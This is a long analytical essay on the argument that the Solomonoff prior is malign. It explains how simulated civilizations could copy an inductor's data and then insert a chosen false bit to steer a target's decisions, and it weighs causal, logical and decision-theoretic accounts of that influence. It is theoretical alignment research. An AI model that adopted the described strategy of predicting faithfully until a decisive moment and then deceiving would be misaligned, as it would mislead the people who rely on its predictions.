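# Whether simulators influence a Solomonoff inductor causally, logically or acausally

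## How a universe inside a program could affect a prediction

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a mathematical model of ideal prediction. A Solomonoff inductor receives a string of bits, such as camera readings, and predicts the next bit by considering every computer program whose output agrees with the string so far. It gives short programs more weight than long ones. Some of the programs compute whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of those. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings would have a reason to influence their program's output. If they succeeded, they would shift an inductor's predictions in some other universe, and so the decisions of anyone who relied on it.

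Most of the debate since then has taken place on two forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and much of it concerns how large the effect would be. A separate question is what kind of influence the beings would have. They can't send anything to the inductor's world in the ordinary sense, and they may live in a computation that nobody ever runs. Whether they have any reason to try to influence the inductor depends on which theory of rational choice is right, and the main theories disagree about cases roughly like this one.

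### The universal prior and its predictions

Start with a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A program p is a finite string of bits, and |p| is its length. The machine reads p and prints bits one after another, perhaps forever. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, gives a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

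The weight 2^(−|p|) is the chance that tosses of a fair coin spell out exactly p. M(x) is therefore the chance that a machine fed coin tosses prints something that starts with x. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, prevents double counting by including a program in the sum only if no shorter initial piece of it already makes the machine print x.

The inductor's probability that the next bit after x is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. After 0101, for instance, the inductor compares the total weight of the programs that print 01011 with that of the programs that print 01010. A few programs print 0101 and then stop printing, so M(x1) and M(x0) add up to slightly less than M(x). The odds M(x1)/M(x0) leave those programs out.

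The formula has no term for running time, so a program loses no weight for computing a universe for billions of years before it prints anything. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) illustrates this by asking which program best predicts what a certain person will type next. One candidate simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the entire universe from its beginning. The third may well be the shortest, since the universe's starting conditions could be simpler to write down than the Earth's. Most of its length would then go into picking out the person's keystrokes. Xu's last candidate simulates a different universe, one whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation. If that universe is simple enough, this program could be shorter still.

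The length of the shortest program for a universe also depends on the machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a fixed translation program, so the shortest lengths on any two machines differ by at most a constant. But the constant can be large, and Sterkenburg points out that two machines can give a particular string probabilities in any ratio. There are therefore many universal priors, and a universe with a short description under one may need a long description under another. No computer can calculate any of these priors exactly.

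### Two programs and one bit

Let x be everything a camera has recorded so far. The numbers in this example are invented and far too small for real physics. Suppose only two programs print x and then keep printing.

The first program is 60 bits long. It computes the universe that contains the camera, locates the camera and prints its readings. Its next output bit is 0. The second program is 50 bits long and computes another universe, whose inhabitants have arranged for the output to match the camera's record so far. Its next output bit is 1. Then M(x1) = 2^(−50) and M(x0) = 2^(−60), so the odds for 1 are 2^10, or 1024 to 1. The inductor gives 1 a probability of about 99.9%.

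If the camera then records a 0, the 50-bit program no longer matches the data and drops out of the sum permanently. The inhabitants can therefore mislead the inductor only once through this program, so they have reason to save the false bit for an important prediction.

The program's 50 bits specify some physical laws, a starting state and a rule for reading off bits. The false prediction isn't written into them, but follows from what the inhabitants do. If they had gone on copying the camera, the weight of 2^(−50) would have counted towards 0, and the inductor would have given 1 no probability. So the prediction goes from one extreme to the other depending on what they decide. But a given program on a given machine has only one output. Nobody edits the program, and whatever the inhabitants decide, they were always going to decide it. Most of the disagreement about what kind of influence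 this is comes from trying to reconcile the prediction's dependence on their decision with the program's fixed output.

We call the inhabitants who do this the simulators, because they have to model the camera's world to copy its data. The target is the inductor whose prediction they want to change, together with whoever acts on that prediction.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano's argument begins with a universe that takes few bits to specify. The usual example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, where a short fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. Xu guesses that this rule, a starting pattern rich enough for intelligent life and a method of reading off bits might together take about 16 bytes, and that 10 to 1000 bytes is a reasonable range for such universes. If such a universe runs for long enough, agents with goals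 may evolve and spread until they control most of it.

Five years after the original post, Christiano retold the story from the agents' point of view in comments on a critical reply, Cohen's *Response to What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*. In his version, a civilization studying physics discovers that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with only 22 states would generate all of its physical laws. The civilization has also studied how other civilizations come to define universal priors, and it knows that some of them use Turing machines. It concludes that its universe has noticeable weight in those priors, and that its behaviour is therefore reflected in them.

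Next the agents have to work out what output channel, or rule for reading bits from their universe, a program might use. In the Game of Life, the channel could be the state of one particular cell, sampled at regular intervals. Xu describes a channel for our universe in which the program, starting in the year 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move iron to and from the Moon would control that program's output. This rule is complicated and has little weight, but simpler ones exist, and agents who understood their own physics could rank the candidates by simplicity.

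The inhabitants can't observe which output channel is in use. In comments to Cohen, Christiano argues that this matters less than one might expect, because the same universe, with the same inhabitants, occurs in a vast number of programs that differ only in the output channel. The inhabitants want some of those programs to print the right string, and they can work on many channels at once. Christiano imagines them writing bits into star-sized clumps of matter or the frequencies of extremely energetic photons, or building a quadrillion cameras. A wrong guess does little damage. If they encode 1 as one photon frequency and 0 as another, and some program's output channel reads the two the other way round, that program prints the whole string inverted. It then fails to match the target's past data and is eliminated long before the bit that matters. Cohen doubts that the inhabitants could choose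 channels better than chance.

The simulators also need to know what to write. According to the 2016 post, they should look across the universes they care about for places where someone uses a universal prior to make important decisions, and prefer places whose version of the prior gives the simulators' universe a lot of weight. Then they copy the data that the inductors in those places receive. They can't do this for every inductor through every channel, so they divide their effort among targets. Spreading it evenly over 1000 targets divides the weight behind each by 1000, the same penalty as about ten extra bits of program. Christiano thinks this penalty is small compared with the number of bits the camera program needs to single out one instrument in an entire universe. The simulators save those bits by aiming only at data streams that matter to someone's decision.

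Agents evolve late, and a channel that starts at the beginning of time will have printed a great deal before they exist. The simulators therefore use channels that start late, for instance after a long delay or after some pattern first appears. An instruction to wait a very large number of steps can be short, because many enormous numbers have short descriptions. The camera program also has to wait until the camera exists.

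At a moment they choose, the simulators stop copying and write the bit they want. Xu considers the objection that a program that predicts well and then changes its behavior must be longer than one that only predicts well. The change adds no length here because agents inside the computation decide to make it for their own reasons, so the program doesn't need an extra instruction for it. Which bit they want depends on their values and on what the target is deciding. Xu's example is a target that uses its inductor to decide which program to write and run next. Simulators who controlled that answer could get the target to run a program that served their goals or recreated them in the target's universe.

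The simulators could also affect the prediction without being certain to act. A program can end in extra bits that determine chance events in its universe. If a civilization has a 1% chance of attempting the scheme, the versions of the program in which it does so have 1/100 of the total weight, which is equivalent to making the program a little under 7 bits longer. In the two-program example, odds of 1024 to 1 would fall to about 10 to 1, and the inductor would still be 91% confident of the false bit.

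### Two nestings

The argument involves two simulations. The simulators model the target's world, and the target's inductor includes the simulators' world among its programs. The argument does not require the target to live inside the simulators' computer, although confusing the two simulations can suggest that it does.

The simulators use their model of the target's world to find out what the camera records and what depends on the next prediction. If they turned the sky green in their model, the sky above the target would stay as it was. They affect the target through the string they write into their output channel, because the inductor gives weight to the program that contains them. The modelling goes both ways in Xu's last candidate for predicting the typist, where the predictor considers a program that computes another universe, and someone in that universe is simulating the typist.

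The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I Confused About the Malign Universal Prior Argument?*, follows the nesting level by level. An outer machine computes a universe with reasoning beings in it. In one corner of that universe, the beings simulate a second universe, where somebody uses an inductor. This inductor runs the outer machine as one of its programs, and the sequence repeats. Whether simulators in such a loop can learn enough to choose their bit well is a serious difficulty for the argument, but the two directions stay distinct however deep the loop goes.

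*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" Is a Special Case of a Simpler Argument* describes a related scenario in which the simulators run many copies of the predictor itself. A predictor in an original, unsimulated universe concludes that it is probably one of the copies, so it predicts what a copy would see next. This influence depends on self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of several indistinguishable situations one is in. The two-program example involves no such uncertainty, because the inductor there adds up program weights without estimating where it is.

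### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

Philosophers usually distinguish theories of rational choice with a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in B only if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind. She has already made her prediction and left when the agent chooses.

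Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. Let q be the probability that B is full. The agent's act can't change q now, so taking B alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. The CDT agent therefore takes both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left B empty, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

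Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. Learning that one had taken only B would be good news, because B would then be full with a probability of 99%. An EDT agent therefore takes only B, which is worth $990,000 on average, rather than both boxes, which are worth $11,000 (a 1% chance of the million plus the certain thousand).

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same advice for a different reason. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result if every computation of that function produced it. The predictor was right because it modelled the agent, which meant computing the same function or something close to it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither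 affects the other, but if the sum came out differently on one, it would come out differently on both. They call this relation subjunctive dependence and treat causal dependence as a special case of it, since a scribe who copies down what a calculator displays also depends on the sum. When the FDT agent imagines taking only B, she therefore imagines the prediction changing too.

EDT and FDT lead to different choices when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. Suppose that a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. An agent following standard EDT refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, though some refined versions of EDT avoid this result. An agent following FDT smokes because the lesion contains no model of her and doesn't depend on what her decision function returns. She would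 also smoke under CDT.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older than FDT and close to it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an algorithm that must choose its own output for a given input. The choice affects every program that calls this algorithm, or any other that always gives the same output, as a subroutine. Dai's agent chooses without first discarding the possibilities that its observations rule out. In the version of UDT now commonly used, the agent picks a policy (a complete plan of what to do on each observation) by how well it does across all the situations the agent initially considered possible.

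The difference appears when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1 million in box B only if it expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing B full. An agent who sees the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, and both CDT and EDT recommend doing so. An agent who follows UDT compares plans instead. Planning to leave the $1,000 behind yields about $990,000 on average, while planning to take both boxes yields about $11,000, so she leaves the $1,000 even when she sees that B is full. FDT gives the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also compares plans, and for most purposes FDT and UDT can be grouped together.

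Philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem for fifty-seven years without reaching a consensus (Neal, 2026). *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* defends CDT but makes one exception to taking both boxes, and it bears on simulators. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious in the way a real one is, a deliberating agent can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. Her choice might then cause the predictor to fill box B, so CDT itself recommends taking only B. CDT's advice can therefore depend on whether a predictor simulates the agent or only has good statistics about her.

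### Three descriptions of the influence

Writers on the universal prior have described the simulators' influence in more than one way. *Changing My Mind about Christiano's Malign Prior Argument* uses the term "acausal attacks". Christiano, in his comments to Cohen, notes that nobody is going to run all the relevant programs, and that the civilization is "imagined or reasoned about" by someone who wants to know what the universal prior predicts. He adds that if this person simulates the civilization's early history to check whether it commits to the scheme, the civilization has an ordinary reason to commit under causal decision theory.

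Suppose the simulators write a 1 and the target predicts 1 because of it. The influence could be causal, in which case the target's hardware runs the program, the simulators' choice is part of that run, and later steps carry it through to the output. It could be logical control, where the program's output is a mathematical fact that depends on what the simulators' decision procedure returns, whether or not anyone runs the program. Or it could be acausal in a stricter sense, where the target only reasons about the simulators and predicts 1 because it has worked out that they would choose 1.

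## The case that the influence is ordinary causation

Suppose the target owns a machine that physically runs every program its inductor considers. One of those programs computes the simulators' universe, so the simulators' deliberation takes place on the target's hardware, as a long series of changes in memory cells that ends in an output bit. The machine adds the program's weight to the total for that bit, and the target reads the resulting prediction and acts on it. Each of these events physically causes the next. The simulators' universe is a process inside the target's, so nothing has to cross from one universe to another.

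If that is right, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* uses the wrong word when it calls the scheme an "acausal attack", at least for programs that somebody runs. The simulators would affect the target the same way any other part of a computer affects the person reading the screen.

### A toy program

A whole universe is hard to trace step by step, so take a program W with a single decision in it. W has already printed the target's past data, and it then does three things:

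1. It computes its universe up to the moment of decision.
2. It runs a decision procedure D on the state of that universe and stores the bit that D returns in memory cell c.
3. It copies the contents of c to the output.

D estimates how good the outcome would be, by the simulators' values, if the target predicted 1 (v1) and if it predicted 0 (v0). D returns 1 if v1 is larger and 0 otherwise. For example, if v1 is 8 and v0 is 3, D returns 1 and W prints 1.

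A program for a realistic universe would have no separate line for D. It would contain only physical laws, a starting state and an output channel, and the deliberation would be a pattern spread over the many cells that represent the simulators' brains or computers. The Moon program in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* is like this, with whoever decides whether to move the iron in the role of D. W puts the decision in one cell so that there is something definite to change.

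### Changing one memory cell

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories on which a cause is, roughly, something one could use to change its effect. Some of these theories rely on interventions, which need no agent. Peter Menzies and Huw Price's 1993 version instead gives free action the central role. That version would fit W badly, because D's answer follows from W's instructions and it is unclear in what sense D acts freely. But the entry gives reasons for thinking free action an inadequate basis for such a theory.

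An intervention is a change made to one thing from outside, which overrides whatever would normally have set it. Judea Pearl's version is easy to apply to a computer. Write an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of the others. With s for the state of the universe, d for the bit D returns and o for the output, W becomes

d = D(s), c = d, o = c.

An intervention on c replaces the equation c = d with c = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Solving them again gives an output of 0 instead of 1, so c is a cause of the output. The earlier steps pass the same test. If v1 is set to 2, D returns 0 because 2 is less than 3, and W prints that 0. So the simulators' estimate of what they stand to gain is also a cause of the output. Setting the output instead leaves c and v1 unchanged, so the dependence runs only from the deliberation to the bit.

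James Woodward's 2003 account adds two conditions to the test. The intervention must affect the output only through c, and it must not be correlated with any other cause of the output. A power surge that flipped both c and the output register would not show whether c affects the output. Rewriting c alone, just after D returns and before W copies it, satisfies both conditions.

In David Lewis's 1973 theory, one event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other, and a cause is an event connected to its effect by a chain of such dependences. To work out what would have happened if D had returned 0, Lewis would imagine a history that matches the real one until just before D returns, departs from it by the smallest possible violation of the laws of nature, and then follows those laws again. In that history, c holds 0 and the machine prints 0, so the printed 1 depends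 causally on what D returned.

To the simulators, the departure would be a miracle, because a single cell would break the rules of W, their physics. In the target's world, it could be a cosmic ray striking a memory chip.

This also resolves part of the puzzle about fixed outputs. W prints 1 every time a machine runs it correctly, and a run in which a cosmic ray flips c is no longer a correct run of W. But the causal claim is about a particular machine on a particular occasion, not W as a mathematical object. The claim is compatible with determinism because that machine would have printed something else if one of its cells had been different.

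Determinism doesn't rule out causation in chess programs either. Suppose a program scores a knight move at 0.4 and a queen move at 1.1, and plays the queen move because its score is higher. It will always play the queen move in the same position with the same settings. But if someone changed the 1.1 to −3, it would play the knight move, and people readily say that the evaluation caused the choice.

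The chess program's evaluation is at least as good a candidate for the cause of its move as any particular voltage. The program could store the number 1.1 in a different part of memory, with different voltages, and still play the queen move, but changing the number would change the move. This is a reply to the objection that the voltages alone cause the move and "evaluation" is only a name for them. The simulators' decision is likewise a pattern in the hardware, and the output varies with the pattern. In both cases, the argument applies whether or not the pattern is conscious.

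### From the bit to the prediction

The output bit still has to change the prediction. In the earlier example with two programs, flipping the decisive cell in the run of the simulators' 50-bit program lowers the inductor's probability for 1 from about 99.9% to zero.

The effect need not be so large, because the same simulators can live in many programs with different output channels. Suppose a thousand 60-bit programs contain the same simulators and print 1, while the single 60-bit camera program prints 0. The odds for 1 are then 1000 to 1. Flipping a cell in one of the thousand runs changes the odds to 999 to 2 and lowers the probability of 1 from 99.9% to 99.8%. Each run's D is a cause of that run's bit and of a small part of the prediction. D would have to change in at least 500 of the runs to make 0 more likely than 1, and no single physical event inside one run can do that.

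So on the causal view, each set of simulators has a real influence, though it may be slight. An agent that counts only the effects of its own run will think less is at stake than it would if it went by the total weight of its universe.

### What the view needs

The causal account requires the inductor to actually run the programs, which is demanding because no computer can calculate the universal prior. As nostalgebraist notes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, beings inside a Turing machine can't strictly use the universal prior, or simulate anyone else who does. A target living in a computable world would have to use an approximation. A perfect Solomonoff inductor that runs every program would need hardware that our physics, as far as anyone knows, doesn't allow.

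In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one commenter proposes a limited inductor that runs every program of some finite length N for at most T steps. It keeps close analogues of the main guarantees of Solomonoff induction, including a bound on its total prediction error relative to any efficient predictor within its limits. Such a machine could literally execute its programs, with D's cells among its own. But another commenter points out that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe, which takes a huge amount of computation to simulate. The same limit would presumably exclude most universes in which simulators take billions of years to evolve. So unless T is enormous, simulators are less likely to get as far as deciding anything in the inductor that makes the causal view literally true.

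In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano raises the related worry that an inductor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is making terrible use of its resources, since it was supposed to use them to be as smart as it could. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy answers that the inductor wouldn't literally simulate the attackers but would reason about what they would do. If so, the causal view can't explain the influence by pointing to a simulation that the inductor runs.

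The causal view also requires the run to include the deliberation. Suppose the target's machine optimizes programs before executing them, and the optimizer determines by some shortcut that D always returns 1, so it replaces D with the constant 1. Then v1 and v0 no longer exist in the hardware, and there is no decision to change. On the causal view, the simulators influence a machine that runs D but not one that replaces it, even though both make the same prediction and the target couldn't tell them apart by their outputs.

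Finally, the simulators have to be located in the run. Suppose that the universe W computes also exists in its own right, with the same laws and starting state, but without anyone computing it. Its inhabitants have the same history as the ones on the target's hardware, so they deliberate in the same way and write the same bit. Changing their decision from 1 to 0 does nothing to the target's memory, so the intervention has no effect on the output. Lewis's test gives the same result, because the nearest history in which these inhabitants choose 0 contains a small local departure in their universe and no change in the target's machine.

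When the question is about causation, Lewis rules out reasoning backward from a different choice to a different past. This excludes the argument that if the simulators had chosen differently, their laws or starting state must have been different, and so W would have been different too. The two decisions match perfectly, but neither produces the other, and no earlier physical event produces both. The target's machine would have printed 1 even if the uncomputed universe had never existed.

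*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a scenario from Wei Dai that involves both causation and mere matching. The simulators build full-scale physical reconstructions of the target's world, with hidden nanobots that can interfere with crucial events. The nanobots causally affect the reconstructions, but they never touch the original world, so they don't cause any shift in its inductor's predictions. Those predictions may well shift, but only because the inductor's data fit a reconstruction as well as they fit the original world.

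These cases limit the causal view without refuting it. They mean that two groups of people with identical thoughts can differ in whether their choice causes anything in the target's world. People can't tell by introspection which group they are in, so those who care only about causal consequences will have to consider how likely they are to be in a run.

### Cohen's write-only tape

Michael Cohen objects that the inhabitants of a program can get no evidence about its output. He pictures a Turing machine that reads random bits from an input tape, computes the inhabitants' universe on its work tapes, and writes to an output tape that it can never read. Nothing written on the output tape can therefore affect the work tapes, where the inhabitants live. Even if one of the work tapes happened to match the output tape exactly, the inhabitants would not be able to notice.

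Cohen argues from symmetry that guessing how their acts affect the output would not help the inhabitants. In his version of the universal prior, machines with fewer internal states are more probable, and all machines with the same number of states are equally probable. If we change every instruction to write 0 in a machine to write 1, and vice versa, the new machine has the same number of states, so it is equally probable, and it computes the same universe with the same inhabitants. But any act that makes the original machine print 1 makes the new one print 0, so inhabitants who want the next bit to be 1 would seem to have no reason to prefer one act to another.

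Cohen illustrates how much the inhabitants don't know with a machine that has two work tapes, an input tape, a binary alphabet and ten states. At each step the machine is in one of 80 possible situations, and its output rule determines whether it writes 0, 1 or nothing in each. That makes 3^80 possible output rules, or about 10^38. Inhabitants who understood everything else about their machine would still have to spread their belief evenly over all of these rules. According to Cohen, intelligence and effort don't help, because no strategy can do better than the uncertainty allows.

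If the inhabitants assume that someone is running them to predict something, they can infer that their output has matched the data so far. Cohen thinks the sensible response is to leave everything alone. Inhabitants who believed that a mismatch would end their world would have a strong reason to prevent one, and he expects them to outnumber those willing to risk their world to output one false bit. At most, he says, they could try to make their world work the way they want observers to believe worlds work. His example is rewarding virtue in the hope that someone outside concludes that virtue is rewarded.

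### Why a whole string is easier to aim than a bit

Christiano accepts the symmetry and agrees that under Cohen's prior nobody can change, for instance, the fraction of strings that begin with 1. But the simulators instead want 1 to be the next bit after the particular string that the target has observed, and the symmetry doesn't rule out changing that prediction.

In a simple example, the target has observed 0110, and the simulators know this. Two equally probable programs contain the simulators. One reads their signal directly, and the other swaps 0 and 1. The simulators don't know which is which, and they can write either 01101 or 01100.

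| The simulators write | The direct program prints | The swapping program prints | Next bit in the program that matches 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 01101 | 10010 | 1 |
| 01100 | 01100 | 10011 | 0 |

Whichever bit the simulators write in fifth place, one of the two programs outputs a 1 there and the other outputs a 0. If the target had no data, the simulators' choice would make no difference to the probability that the fifth bit is 1. But the target does have data, and the swapping program gets the first bit wrong. Only the direct program remains, and it predicts whatever the simulators wanted, so they never had to find out which encoding was in use.

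This works only because the simulators know the past data. If they didn't know what the target had seen and picked the first four bits at random, they would be as likely to write 1001 as 0110. If they wrote 1001 and then the 1 they wanted, the swapping program would print 01100 and push the prediction towards 0. This would be as likely as a push towards 1, so the symmetry would return in full. Cohen asks about this case in the exchange, and Christiano replies that the simulators' aim is defined in terms of the known string. Whether they could learn that string is a separate problem.

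The symmetry also applies to the camera program that the target would like to rely on. That program has to turn some physical quantity into bits, and it has a twin that swaps them. Christiano points out that guessing between two encodings halves the weight of both the simulators' program and the camera program, so the odds between them don't change. Not every universal prior has this symmetry. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, reporting the value of a Game of Life cell is simpler than reporting its reverse, which would give the simulators a reason to bet on the direct reading from the start.

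Christiano argues that Cohen's 3^80 rules are the wrong set to count, because none of them reads data from a camera. To do that, a machine would need many extra states to locate a particular device, follow it through space and interpret the magnetization of its hard drive. Most output rules still produce rubbish once machines with extra states are included, so Christiano compares the small fraction that read the camera with the small fraction that read events simulators might control. Purely for illustration, he suggests that 2^(−1000) of the rules might read a given camera on Earth and 2^(−600) might read the highest-energy events in the universe. Simulators who controlled those events would then control 2^400 times as much weight as the camera has. He accepts Cohen's point that no strategy can beat the uncertainty about the channel, but replies that the camera's program is subject to the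 same uncertainty and that nobody chose the camera's position to make it easy to read.

The simulators can also use many channels at once instead of relying on a single guess. Christiano argues that, for many kinds of rule, building the dataset in more places proportionally raises its chance of being read. Cohen objects that a rational agent doesn't act on a wild guess. Offered a choice between a sure reward of 0.9 and a gamble with an even chance of 1 or nothing, it wouldn't toss a coin and then act as if it knew how the gamble would turn out. Christiano answers that guessing at random is only one of the simulators' possible strategies, and that they will use another if it gives them more influence.

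I think the replies are strong enough to defeat the claim of total ignorance, and Cohen partly concedes the point. Late in the exchange, he notes that simulators who wrote out a particular 1000-bit string somewhere in their world would make their output more likely to contain it, since the output is probably simple to describe in terms of the world that produces it. He still thinks their control would be very imprecise. He puts the penalty for a good guess about the channel at 40 bits, and later at 25, which corresponds to a chance of about one in 34 million. He also suspects that a program that looked for important predictions directly, with no inhabitants involved, would be considerably shorter than one that relied on simulators. But a 25-bit penalty only lowers the weight of the simulators' program and doesn't make their influence impossible.

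This uncertainty doesn't affect whether the simulators are causes. Someone who presses an unmarked switch in a strange house may turn on a light in another room without ever finding out. She caused the light to go on, though she couldn't have used the switch to signal to anyone. Similarly, flipping c changes W's output whether or not anyone inside W knows that the output exists. Pearl's, Woodward's and Lewis's tests for causation don't depend on what the cause knows. Cohen even presupposes an effect when he objects that the inhabitants can't tell which effect their acts have. The write-only tape puts only the simulators' ability to steer in doubt, and only part of that ability if they know the target's data.

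In some programs, the causation itself is missing, but for a different reason. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers output channels outside a civilization's light cone, which its signals can never reach, and channels that read a cell so often that physics may not permit anyone to set it each time. If W copied its output from such a channel instead of from c, the simulators could understand the channel perfectly and still have no effect on what W prints.

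## The case that the influence is logical control

In his exchange with Cohen, Christiano objects to the idea that the simulators are trying to steer "their" Turing machine. The same simulators live in infinitely many machines, which turn their universe into bits in different ways, and they don't favour any one machine. They want M(x1), the total weight of the programs that print the target's data x followed by a 1, to be larger than M(x0).

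M(x1) is a number determined by the choice of universal machine and string. Like the sum of the first hundred primes, it would have the same value in a world without computers, so if the simulators influence it, they can't do so by changing a computer's memory. On the logical view, their influence consists in one mathematical fact, the value of M(x1), depending on another, the output of their decision procedure.

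The dependence itself is easy to write down. Let w be the total weight of the programs that contain the simulators, fit the data and print whatever bit the simulators decide to write next. Let b1 and b0 be what all the other programs contribute to M(x1) and M(x0), and let d be the simulators' bit. Then

M(x1) = b1 + w·d

M(x0) = b0 + w·(1 − d).

If w is much larger than b1 and b0, the inductor confidently predicts whatever d is. These equations hold even if nobody runs anything.

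### One machine or many

Cohen agrees that the inhabitants occur in infinitely many machines, but he thinks they can reason as if there were only one. They suppose that they really live in one particular machine, and they give each machine that contains them a probability in proportion to its weight. Then they ask how likely it is that their machine's output has some property they want, which can be quite specific, such as beginning with data that indicate an important use of the prior. Let T be the total weight of the machines that contain them, and A the weight of those whose output also has the property. Christiano considers A, and Cohen considers A/T. Since T is the same whatever the inhabitants do, an act changes A/T exactly when it changes A, and in the same direction. Cohen finds his version easier to think with because it makes clear how little an inhabitant knows about the output.

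This works for weights and probabilities, but the simulators also care about what the target does with its prediction. In the earlier case, a thousand programs that contain the simulators print 1, and one equally long camera program prints 0. An inhabitant might ask what would happen if the bit changed only in her own machine, whichever that is. The target would still expect a 1. This holds for each of the thousand machines, so averaging over them doesn't help, and she concludes that her choice hardly matters. If she instead supposes that the bit changes in all thousand at once, the probability of 1 drops from 99.9% to zero. Cohen avoids this mistake by having the inhabitants' behaviour change the outputs of all their machines together. But asking which machine one is in doesn't settle whether to suppose that the bit changes in the others too.

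A side dispute about randomizing depends on the same point. Christiano suggests that the simulators could save resources by carrying out the scheme only with some probability. Cohen doesn't see how randomizing between two policies could be worth more than either policy. Christiano replies that the value of the scheme isn't proportional to its weight. If the simulators outweigh the camera program 1000 to 1, the target assigns 99.9% probability to their bit. If they act in only half the versions of their universe, they still outweigh it 500 to 1, and the target assigns 99.8%. They use half the resources on average and lose almost no influence. This calculation makes sense only for simulators who think of their policy as determining what happens in all the versions together.

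### Changing a cell and changing an answer

The toy program W ran a decision procedure D on the state s of its universe, and D returned 1 because the simulators valued a prediction of 1 at 8 and a prediction of 0 at only 3. Suppose now that two programs contain this decision. Each has a memory cell that receives D's answer (c1 and c2) and an output that copies the cell (o1 and o2):

d = D(s), c1 = d, c2 = d, o1 = c1, o2 = c2.

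A cosmic ray that strikes a machine running the first program replaces c1 = d with c1 = 0. This changes only o1, and only on that machine. If we instead suppose that D returns 0, we replace the first equation, d = D(s), with d = 0. Both cells and both outputs then change on every machine that runs either program, and M(x1) changes too.

| | Flip one cell in one run of W | Suppose that D returns 0 |
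|---|---|---|
| That run prints | 0 | 0 |
| Another run of W, elsewhere, prints | 1 | 0 |
| A machine that has replaced D with its known answer prints | 1 | 0 |
| W's contribution to M(x1) | stays the same | falls to zero |

In the third row, the optimizer works out D's answer by a shortcut and stores it as a constant. It stored a 1 because D returns 1, so if D returned 0, a correct optimizer would have stored a 0. The same reasoning applies to the uncomputed universe that matches W's in every detail. Its inhabitants can't affect the target's hardware, but they decide by running D on s, so if their answer were different, D's answer would be different everywhere.

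*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an example that shows why someone might want to treat separate occurrences as one choice. A deterministic AI system and a perfect copy of it sit in distant rooms with identical inputs, and each has a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too, although no signal passes between them. Each can then either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Each can be certain that the other will do the same, so Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to reason about what one gains by taking the thousand while the copy sends the million. The simulators stand in this relation to their counterparts in every other program where D runs on s.

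### How FDT and UDT state the supposition

Theories that maximize expected utility score an act by adding up, over the possible outcomes, the value of each outcome times the probability that it would come about if the agent acted that way. Yudkowsky and Soares treat EDT, CDT and FDT as three readings of that "if". Write V for the value of the outcome, e for what the agent has observed, P for her beliefs and G for a graph of what depends on what. The three theories then choose the act a that maximizes

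- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = e)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = e)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, e) = a)).

E stands for expected value, and "do" is a Pearl-style intervention, which overwrites one variable. A CDT agent overwrites the variable for her physical act, while an FDT agent overwrites the variable for the output of the mathematical function she is computing. The FDT agent's model therefore has to contain a variable that refers to the model itself. This self-reference is harmless, because she can have a variable for the output without knowing its value, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

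The formulas also treat observations differently: a CDT agent who learns something updates her beliefs, while an FDT agent overwrites a different variable, the one for her function's output on the new input. This difference matters to simulators in a universe with chance events. Suppose that D receives the state s in 400 of the thousand programs, and a slightly different state s′ in the other 600 because a particle decayed at a different moment. If only D(s) changes from 1 to 0, there are 600 programs for 1 and 401 for 0, counting the camera program, and the target still gives 1 a probability of about 60%. If D returns 0 on both inputs, the probability falls to zero. Simulators who choose a whole policy, as UDT recommends, can therefore move all the weight, while those who choose only for the state they observe can move only the programs in which D receives that state.

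Dai's original version of UDT seems well suited to the simulators' problem because its agent cares about how the runs of a list of programs turn out. To estimate what would happen in those programs given each of its possible outputs, the agent uses a "mathematical intuition" module, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims the agent can't settle by proof. Dai doesn't specify how this module works. Yudkowsky and Soares leave a similar gap in FDT. They want an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and returns the agent's beliefs about a scenario in which that sentence is true, but they don't know how to define one, so they require the agent to start with a graph that already contains the logical dependencies. Nobody has shown how to work out such a graph from evidence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

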